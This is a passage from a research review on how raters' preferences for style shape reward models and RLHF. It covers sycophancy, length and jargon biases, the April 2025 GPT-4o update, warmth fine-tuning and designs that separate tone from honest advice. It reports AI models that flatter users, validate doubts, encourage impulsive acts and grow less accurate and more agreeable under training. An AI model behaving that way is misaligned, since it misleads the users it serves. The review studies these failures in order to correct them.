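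The higher figure also has limits, because the new message is a request for an acceptable action. A reward model that scores acceptable actions highly is then rewarding replies that follow the instruction. The result shows that the model can distinguish the actions, but not that it would score the acceptable one higher if a user wanted help with something else, such as keeping credit for a colleague's work. Moral Stories comes closer to testing an unprompted preference, since its prompts don't include a request for good behaviour.

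The near-perfect scores also depended on short, closely matched descriptions. ETHICS includes long Reddit posts as well. On these, even with the new message, the five models scored an acceptable post above an unacceptable one only 58% to 66% of the time. Most users' moral problems probably resemble the long posts more than the short descriptions.

Results from a test of social bias were similarly easy to misread. Given the sentence "My professor is a Hispanic man", a reward model might have to choose between a stereotype about illegal immigration and the irrelevant sentence "The knee was bruised". One model, InternLM2-7B, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of such pairs, which could look like restraint. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to about 13%.

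### LLM judges that punish rudeness more than error

None of these tests of reward models varied courtesy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) came closer, in a test of LLM judges. The researchers made several altered versions of one model's replies to the 500 questions in the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. For one version, they changed an important fact in each reply by hand. For the others, they had a language model rewrite the replies, with instructions to keep every factual claim. An LLM judge then compared each version with a baseline model's replies.

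| Change to the replies | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Made repetitive and bland | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Made as short as possible | 63% |
| Made sarcastic | 96% |

A model that had won half its comparisons would still win about 43% if every reply contained a factual error, but only 2% if every reply were sarcastic. This suggests that a courteous reply with a serious mistake would easily beat a rude reply without one.

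The comparison is a little unfair to the judge. The researchers asked for an "obnoxious and irritating tone", which most users would dislike too, while the false replies each contained only one altered fact. A reply recommending that the user deceive a colleague would be entirely wrong, and a judge might score it lower than a reply with a single factual error. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also much weaker than today's models and may have missed some errors. A stronger judge would probably catch more of them, but it could still score rude replies lower than false ones.

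Feuer and colleagues also had LLM judges score replies for style, correctness, safety, completeness and conciseness, and give each reply an overall score. Across the models they compared, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. They conclude that the judges gave style far more weight than the instructions called for.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than the altered replies. The same judge gave all the scores, so it may have formed an overall impression and then scored style to match, much as Hosking and colleagues suspect human raters do with errors. Most of the models also had nearly identical safety scores, and a criterion that barely varies can't explain much of the difference between models, even if the judge gives it a lot of weight.

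Arena-Hard-Auto consists mostly of technical questions, so it doesn't show how LLM judges treat moral advice. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by testing emotional intelligence. Twenty models responded to 100 interpersonal dilemmas, such as whether to tell your parents that your younger brother is being bullied after he has begged you not to, and then judged the replies. A group of 102 people also rated replies from nine of the models, and the judges' combined ranking agreed with the human ranking better than any single judge's did.

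Length made a large difference, although the researchers had suggested a 250-word limit to prevent this. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 115 words and came last, while its predecessor averaged 228 and came fourth. The newer model is unlikely to have had so much less emotional intelligence. When Zhao and colleagues excluded the models that wrote far less than the limit, length no longer had a significant effect.

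In their written explanations, the judges most often praised replies for being actionable, clear and well structured. These are virtues in advice, but the warm, evasive reply to the user who took a colleague's credit has them too, since it tells the user in two clear sentences what to say to the colleague and what to do next. The judges might still have marked it down for dishonesty. But the models in this study were all giving their ordinary advice, so the judges seldom had to choose between a reply that helped the user and one that was fair to somebody else.

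## How raters' preferences for style pass into training

Developers train new models on ratings and automated scores like these, so raters' tastes can become models' habits. Suppose raters slightly prefer warm replies. A reward model may learn that preference, and training may then produce a model that is warm nearly all the time, even when it is helping someone take credit for a colleague's work. The argument that this happens has four premises:

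1. People's ratings partly reward style.
2. Reward models learn to reward the same style.
3. Optimisation makes the rewarded style much more common.
4. The checks that developers ordinarily run don't reveal the change.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and some of it suggests that reward models also acquire tastes that the raters never had.

### Style in the ratings

Raters reward some styles more clearly than others. Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook errors in assertive replies. But Zhou and colleagues found that hedges were only a slight disadvantage in the preference data they examined, and Cheng and colleagues found no reliable effect of a warm tone in their factorial experiment.

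Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for style preferences in 2,500 pairs of replies from Skywork, a collection of public preference datasets that developers have used to train reward models. When only one of the two replies was formatted as a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, those win rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

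Raw counts can mix up features, because a reply full of technical terms may also contain more expertise. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite replies twice to create counterfactual pairs, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

People still preferred lists, choosing the more structured version about nine times in ten. But they chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The raters behind the training data had apparently valued something that tends to accompany jargon, such as expertise, and would have been happier to get it in plain English. (They were different people, so their tastes may also have differed.)

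### What reward models learn

A reward model trained on those ratings isn't given the raters' reasons. It can lower its training loss by rewarding anything that helps predict which response raters preferred, and jargon is easier to detect than expertise. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, no matter how much data there is. A function that rewards jargon may fit about as well as one that rewards expertise.

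Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. The table compares how often people and reward models favoured the version of a reply with more of each feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List layout | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less than people |

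The reward models closely matched people's preferences on lists but reversed them on length, favouring the longer version when most people preferred the shorter one. They didn't favour jargon overall, but they penalised it much less than people did. They also tended to favour vague replies, and their preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of those pairs.

Across the five features, people tended slightly to choose the response with less of a feature (average correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose the one with more (+0.36). Much of the bias therefore arises when the model learns from the ratings, and a developer who inspected only the raters would miss it.

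The size of this effect is uncertain. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage for human judgments has a margin of error of up to about ten points, and all four reward models learned from the same collection. The rewriting also didn't always isolate the feature being tested. In the paper's example of extra length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise also gained advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. The researchers judged the vague replies themselves because the questions required expertise, and they presumably knew what result they hoped for.

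*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes sycophancy to the preference distribution rather than to a failure of reward modelling. But it assumes a reward model trained on infinite data, which rules out many of the errors that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because sycophancy is one of the features on which the reward models' preferences were close to people's.

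As LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer judges may do better, but a developer who replaced human raters with judges like these would add a preference for agreement that the people in this experiment didn't have.

Training on preferences can also make a reward model reward style less. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small reward model, one trained without and one with a dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each text for 19 features and estimated how many points each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same.

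| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The two versions' scores covered ranges of similar width, so a change of scale doesn't explain the fall in the reward for eloquence. After training, an eloquent but harmful reply would usually have scored lower than a clumsy but harmless one, because harmlessness added more than twice as much to the score as eloquence did. Training on the preference data made this reward model's scores depend more on conduct and less on eloquence.

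The reward model was still sensitive to tone. Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite about 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only positivity had a reliable effect, and it was small. The odds that rewriting turned a correct score into a wrong one rose by 13% when it made the preferred reply less positive, and by 12% when it made the rejected reply more positive.

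Even before the rewriting, the reward model scored the reply that humans had rejected higher in 26% of the pairs, but not all of these were mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither reply in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers found many pairs hard to tell apart by eye, so some of the human choices were probably close to random.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A reward model's slight preference can have a large effect because training doesn't merely copy it. In RLHF, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old one's. Lamparth and colleagues use a standard formula for the best possible result:

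π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers prompt x with reply y, π(y | x) is the same probability after training, and r is the reward. ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the total over all possible replies gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose raters prefer replies with a compliment by 52 to 48 when everything else is equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, the compliment adds ln(52/48) = 0.08 to the reward. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.08 / 0.05) = exp(1.6), or about 5. A starting model that compliments the user in 10% of its replies has odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are about 5 to 9, so the trained model compliments the user in about 35% of its replies.

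The multiplier of 5 is also (52/48)²⁰. It is as if a compliment's chances depended on a panel of 20 raters, each with the same slight preference, who had to be unanimous. A lower β means a bigger panel:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies with a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 35% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 86% |

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The formula describes perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* acknowledges that reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and that model capacity and computing power limit how closely training can approach the optimum.

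The condition that everything else is equal also matters a great deal. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which summarises the theory, the direction in which training shifts a model depends on the covariance between endorsement and the learned reward among the starting model's replies. For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the direction depends on whether replies with the feature earn a higher average reward than replies without it.

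Suppose replies with compliments are also less informative, which lowers their score by 0.2 points. They then score 0.12 points lower overall, and with β at 0.05, their share falls from 10% to about 1%. The raters still like compliments, but the missing information lowers the score more than the compliments raise it. If complimentary replies are better in other ways, their share will grow even if raters are indifferent to compliments. A style bias is therefore most dangerous where the reward model can't detect differences in quality, because nothing then counteracts the bias.

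### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests how raters' preferences for style can pass into the training of a commercial product. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too eager to please. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

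In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that its GPT‑4o update relied too much on short-term feedback and made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a more detailed account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

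Reweighting the reward signals could make training encourage flattery even if each signal scores it the same as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 points and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20 points. If the weights change to 30% and 70%, flattery raises the combined score by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05 points.

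This doesn't prove that users' ratings caused the problem. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suggests that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem together. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also says that a thumbs-down is often useful, because it usually means something went wrong.

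The update changed what the model said as well as how it said it. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some of OpenAI's expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. They may have been noticing the most visible symptom of sycophancy.

### Training a model to be warm

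*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested whether changing a model's manner also affects its accuracy. A change in manner alone might be cloying but fairly harmless. The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with language models and had each model reply rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, then compared each with its original version on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

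| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average without added context | 7.4 |
| The user expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| The user stated a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user stated a false belief and expressed emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points. This presumably reflects the harder conditions, since the average increases on the four sets of plain questions were between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

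Training by itself doesn't seem to have caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models' replies were shorter than the original models' (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

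An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also reports that simply instructing two models to be warm led to similar but smaller and less consistent increases in errors.

One possible explanation is that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths, so a model trained to sound like them may pick up both habits. Another is that the rewriting altered some of the advice. If a warm rewrite turned "No, that's wrong" into "I can see why you'd think that!", the models would have learned directly from their training data to avoid contradicting users. The researchers also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

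The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, so it involved no raters or reward model. It shows that making a model warm can make its answers worse, but it can't show that raters' tastes make models warm. Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from endorsement in written text, which is easier than separating them in a model.

### Why ordinary checks can miss the change

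A developer who tested only general ability and refusal of harmful requests would have had little reason to worry about the warm models. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Asking users is no better if they like the change. In OpenAI's trial, users' approval partly reflected the same taste that the thumbs signal had rewarded. The company's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of its required pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy.

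The obvious remedy is to find the unwanted style and penalise it. Lamparth and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with a penalty on length:

reward after penalty = original reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The experiment used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. At the highest value, 8, a reply lost 8 points for every extra 100 tokens.

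| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

(In the third row, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The penalty made replies shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because suppressing one feature pushes the model towards another that the reward model also scores highly.

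Dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten a reply, and reward models tend to reward confidence anyway. These two facts explain the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which could also come from the model having fewer words in which to work out its answer. There was no reliable change in sycophancy.

The runs without a penalty used an ordinary reward model, and confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. This is evidence against a version of the third premise in which optimisation enlarges every bias in every training run.

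Developers usually test reward models on a fixed set of replies, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can reliably show whether correcting a reward model helped or did harm. Their proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test data. The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. After training, however, one model improves without picking up a new bias, another improves but picks one up, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the fourth only gets worse.

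The effect of a length penalty depends on which replies the starting model tends to write. The same penalty could make one model overconfident, because its short replies are overconfident, and another merely brisk, because its short replies just leave out the greeting. A test on replies from another source can't show which will happen.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' published correction for length. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but training and selection compare replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favored shorter replies on a set of general questions after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five reward models tested favored longer replies after the correction, and one picked correct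 answers 3.6 percentage points less often than before.

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that it had swapped one bias for another. Five made replies worse in at least one reported setting, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Twelve others improved the trained model's replies, but the papers didn't report what happened to the other biases. The remaining 13 weren't tested this way. Many of these corrections may still work well despite the lack of evidence.

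So the fourth premise holds for the checks developers have ordinarily used, but the change can be detected. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem, and the trivia questions revealed the damage from the length penalty. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

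### Changing the training data

A developer can add training pairs that make a feature less predictive of the winning reply, instead of penalising the feature in the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply. They kept the same winner and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

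The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List layout | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically reliable. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though this could be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured agreement slightly less than people did, and favoured lists about as much as people did. In the new pairs, the added feature appears only in the losing reply, so the reward model learns to penalise it, even if ignoring it would be better.

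A reward model that disagrees more with human raters isn't necessarily worse. The human majority is a sensible standard for whether a reply is too vague. But if people sometimes reward flattery that the facts don't warrant, a reward model that scores flattery lower than they do may be an improvement.

Training on ties aims to keep style from affecting a reward model's scores. A tie is a pair of replies that are equally good but differ in style, such as the warm and blunt replies that both tell the user to give their colleague credit. The warm reply is labeled the winner half the time and the blunt reply the other half, so warmth doesn't help predict the winner.

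Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why collecting more ordinary ratings doesn't establish whether warmth predicts the winner because raters like it or because warm replies tend to be more thorough. Further ratings from the same source will contain the same pattern in either case.

Moya and colleagues work with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π gives each reply an implicit reward of β · ln(π / π_ref), plus a constant that cancels when we compare replies to the same prompt. If m is the difference in implicit reward between the two replies in a tie, the average penalty is

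−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when m is 0 and the model scores both replies equally. If the model scores the warm reply 2 points higher, the penalty is 1.13, and training pushes the gap back towards zero. The push is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie has no effect when the scores are already equal.

Some ties are therefore much more useful than others. Moya and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a developer who can see only the gaps should choose the ties with the largest gaps, in either direction. This takes little compute because it requires only the model's probabilities for each reply. In tests that included large language models, their selection methods reduced reliance on unwanted features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

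Both methods require someone to decide which features shouldn't matter. Labeling a gentle condolence and a cold one as a tie, for example, would teach a model that gentleness is optional. The developer also has to change the style without changing the substance, which is hard for the same reasons that writing a good counterfactual pair is hard.

### Using differences between raters

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, propose a method that does not require naming the unwanted features in advance. It keeps only what raters' preferences have in common. If one rater likes jargon and accuracy while another likes compliments and accuracy, it keeps accuracy. They prove that this can recover the genuine factors if every rater cares about all of them, no spurious factor influences every rater, and each rater's reward is a weighted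 sum of the factors.

The method works only under demanding conditions. It can't distinguish a style bias that all raters share from a genuine preference, so if they all find confident replies more convincing, it will keep confidence. Because it keeps only the factors that all raters share, it can also drop an important one, such as giving the colleague credit, if a single rater doesn't care about it. The method is therefore most useful for removing personal quirks and least useful for removing a weakness common to nearly everyone.

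### Using less human feedback

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces sycophancy to people's preferences and presents this as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by other models. Rules could help where the norm is clear, because a rule that the user must credit a colleague's work applies however charming the reply is. But a model has to apply the rule, so the model's biases replace the raters'. The LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose agreeable replies far more often than people did.

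The same paper proposes a correction to the reward that prevents sycophancy from growing while changing the trained model as little as possible. It proves that this correction is the unique best solution to the problem as the paper defines it, but does not establish how much it would help in practice.

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing its effect on a trained model. They suggest using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select the best of several replies from each. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Even a good result wouldn't rule out that the model had swapped one of these features for another that wasn't measured. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models on fixed pairs and a general benchmark, so we can't infer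 from the fall from 39.4% to 32.5% how a language model trained with them would behave.

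## Study designs that separate style from norm adherence

To correct a reward model, a developer has to know whether raters were responding to a reply's style or to its adherence to norms. Regression can adjust existing votes for features such as length, but it depends on the replies that models happened to write. Experimenters can learn more by changing the replies deliberately, although changing only one feature of a text is harder than it seems.

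### Crossing warmth with honesty

A factorial design for the example about giving a colleague credit collects ratings for all four replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate group of raters scores each reply from 1 to 7 and the average scores are:

| | Honest | Evasive | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| **Blunt** | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| **Gain from warmth** | 1.0 | 1.2 | |

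The average effect of warmth is (1.0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.1 points, and the average effect of honesty is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7 points. The interaction is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so warmth raises the score of an honest reply slightly less than that of an evasive one. That might just be because honest replies already score closer to the top of the scale.

The full table shows that raters prefer honesty in either tone, even though the warm evasive reply outscores the blunt honest one by 5.0 to 4.6. The warm honest reply scores highest, so a developer whose model can write it doesn't have to choose between pleasing raters and being fair to the colleague.

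A regression gives the same results:

rating = b₀ + b₁·warm + b₂·honest + b₃·warm·honest + error

If "warm" is ½ for warm replies and −½ for blunt ones, and "honest" is ½ for honest replies and −½ for evasive ones, then b₀ is the overall average of 4.75, b₁ is 1.1, b₂ is 0.7 and b₃ is −0.2. If the analyst uses 1 and 0 instead, b₁ becomes 1.2, because it then measures the effect of warmth only among evasive replies. A paper that reports b₁ should say which coding it used.

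Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each rater scores one reply. A study then needs about 31 × (1.5 / effect)² raters in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many.

| Effect | Size | Raters needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.1 | about 60 |
| Honesty | 0.7 | about 145 |
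| Interaction | −0.2 | about 7,000 |

Sun and Wang, who crossed praise with agreement, calculated that 128 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction, which by convention is a full standard deviation in a design like theirs. The interaction they found was about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size requires at least 350 people, and they had 224.

The design has two weaknesses that adding raters won't fix. First, with four replies about one email, the experimenter can't tell whether raters like warmth in general or just the sentence "That sounds like a hard conversation". The experiment needs many scenarios and several warm phrasings, and the regression should include terms for the scenario and the rater. Second, the sizes of the effects depend on how warm the warm replies are and how bad the evasive advice is. If warmth raises ratings by 1.1 points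 and honesty raises them by 0.7, raters don't necessarily care more about warmth, because a worse deception might have lowered the rating by three points.

In a pretest by Sun and Wang, people rated the praising chatbot 0.70 points more complimentary than the neutral one, but most of that gap disappeared in the main study. Experimenters should therefore ask people how warm each version seems in the main study as well as beforehand.

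### Rewriting replies twice

Hand-written replies are practical for a few scenarios but not for thousands. In counterfactual rewriting, a language model changes one feature of existing replies, following an instruction such as "make this warmer and change nothing else". Language models also tend to tidy a text while they rewrite it, so a comparison between a rewrite and its original may reflect the tidying as well as the intended change.

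Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Starting with a blunt reply, the model first rewrites it as a warm one, then rewrites the warm version as a blunt one. The analyst compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

effect of warmth = R(Re(y, warm)) − R(Re(Re(y, warm), blunt))

Here, y is the original reply, Re(y, warm) is its warm rewrite, and R is the score from a reward model. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so any unintended changes it makes consistently should cancel out.

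Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, correcting the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, but the single-rewrite estimate didn't.

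The double rewrite showed much smaller effects of length in real reward models than a simple comparison of long and short replies did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Some of the bias is probably real, since the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested with the double rewrite still favoured longer replies.

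The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the reply has the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for warmth, because a model asked to be warm may soften the advice and a model asked to be blunt may sharpen it, and those changes would not cancel.

The first rewrite can also remove the advice. If it changes "Tell your colleague the work was theirs" to "Let your colleague know how much they contributed", the second rewrite cannot recover the original advice. The final two replies may differ only in warmth, but comparing them measures how warmth affects judgments of evasive replies.

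### Catching changes in conduct

Such changes are easy to miss because the rewrite reads well. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. A version of Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It had reversed the student's premise and deleted a hedge. (The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged some changes.)

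The examples in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper have a similar problem. A plain reply says that research has shown the health benefits of exercise. The flattering version praises the user's question, but it also drops the reference to research and adds an exaggerated remark about how "perfectly" exercise suits good health. A rater who rejects it may dislike the exaggeration more than the flattery.

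Researchers use several kinds of check:

- **Instructions and automatic limits.** *VoirDire* (2026) tells the rewriter to keep every fact, number, name and claim, and sets limits on word overlap and length. This is cheap, but "the work was theirs" and "the work was not theirs" overlap almost completely.
- **Scores from other models.** *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two models score how well each rewrite changes only its target. One of the two, GPT-5-mini, is also the rewriter, and may be blind to its own habits.
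- **Human inspection.** *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) made two sets of edits to papers, one that left the soundness of the research alone and one that damaged it. Three postgraduate researchers checked the damaging edits. One author checked ten harmless edits of each type and found no mistakes, though a clean sample of ten is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

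Studies of manner would also benefit from two matched sets of edits, one that changes the moral advice in a reply and one that changes only its tone. A judge of the advice should react to the first set and ignore the second. To check the tone edits, two people who don't know the purpose of the study could each write down what the reply tells the user to do. If their answers differ between the two versions, the experimenter would discard the pair.

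Even a faithful rewrite changes some words unrelated to the attribute being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The researchers recommend comparing such edits with paraphrases that change the same share of words. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice this way, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The method did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

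A study of warmth could compare each original reply with a warmer version and with a paraphrase that keeps the original tone. If adding warmth changes 15% of an LLM judge's verdicts and paraphrasing changes 14%, the judge may just be unstable. But if nearly all the changes after adding warmth favour the warmer reply, while the changes after paraphrasing go both ways, the judge probably does favour warmth.

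### Pairs validated by five people

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wanted to know whether the parts of a language model that produce moral judgments respond specifically to morality, so they used pairs of phrases that differ in one kind of norm. A moral pair might contrast comforting a crying child with mocking one, while an etiquette pair might contrast greeting a party's host with avoiding them. Other pairs concerned prudence, aesthetics or evidence, and some involved no judgment of anyone's conduct.

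Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which category the researchers had intended. For each pair, they chose the better version and said whether it involved a judgment of someone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated how far the difference was a matter of each of the five standards, from 0 to 3. The researchers had fixed the rule for keeping a pair before anyone rated it:

1. At least four of the five people chose the intended version as better.
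2. At least four saw the intended class of standard (moral, some other norm or none).
3. The median moral rating was at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the rest.

They kept 227 pairs. The average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for those about other norms. Agreement on which version was better was 0.977, where 1 is perfect, but agreement on the exact kind of standard was 0.738. People can apparently be sure that one action is better but less sure why, which is a good reason to ask both questions.

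In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Removing them makes the comparison cleaner but excludes cases where manners and morals overlap, such as a cold message of condolence, so the results may not apply to those cases. The phrases were also only a few words long, and a full reply has many more places where an unintended difference could go unnoticed.

The procedure would work well for the credit example. Raters could see two versions and rate how much they differ in honesty, courtesy and clarity. If a supposedly polite rewrite scored 2 for honesty, the experimenter would know it had changed the advice.

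### Judging conduct apart from liking

Validation tells an experimenter whether a pair differs as intended. To find out whether a single reply meets a norm, the simplest approach is to ask about the norm item by item instead of asking how good the reply is. A checklist for the credit example could ask:

- Does the reply tell the user to say whose work it was?
- Does it tell the user to correct the record with the people at the meeting?
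- Does it suggest wording that would hide who did the work?

Each question has a yes or no answer, and the person checking should quote the sentence that supports their answer. None of the questions mentions warmth or helpfulness.

Some evidence suggests that checklists make people's judgments more consistent. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executives' tasks, people ranked replies by preference, scored them on a rubric and completed a checklist. Different people agreed most on the checklist. Their preferences also tracked their rubric scores more closely than either tracked the checklist, so a rubric with broad criteria may largely measure how much people like a reply. These were business tasks, and agreement could be lower on moral questions.

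A good checklist keeps items about wording apart from items about conduct. In *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored five behaviours separately: emotional validation, indirect language, endorsing the user, accepting the user's framing and suggesting only coping strategies. Readers who want to know about conduct can leave out the first two.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores substance and acknowledgement of the user separately. A simulated user and a model exchange five messages each, with the user usually pressing for a particular answer. An LLM judge then checks ten rules. Seven concern substance, such as resisting pressure, updating on new evidence and stating the conclusion clearly. Three concern the user, such as acknowledging what they shared without exaggerating it. The rules allow any amount of politeness, provided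 the user can still find the reply's conclusion.

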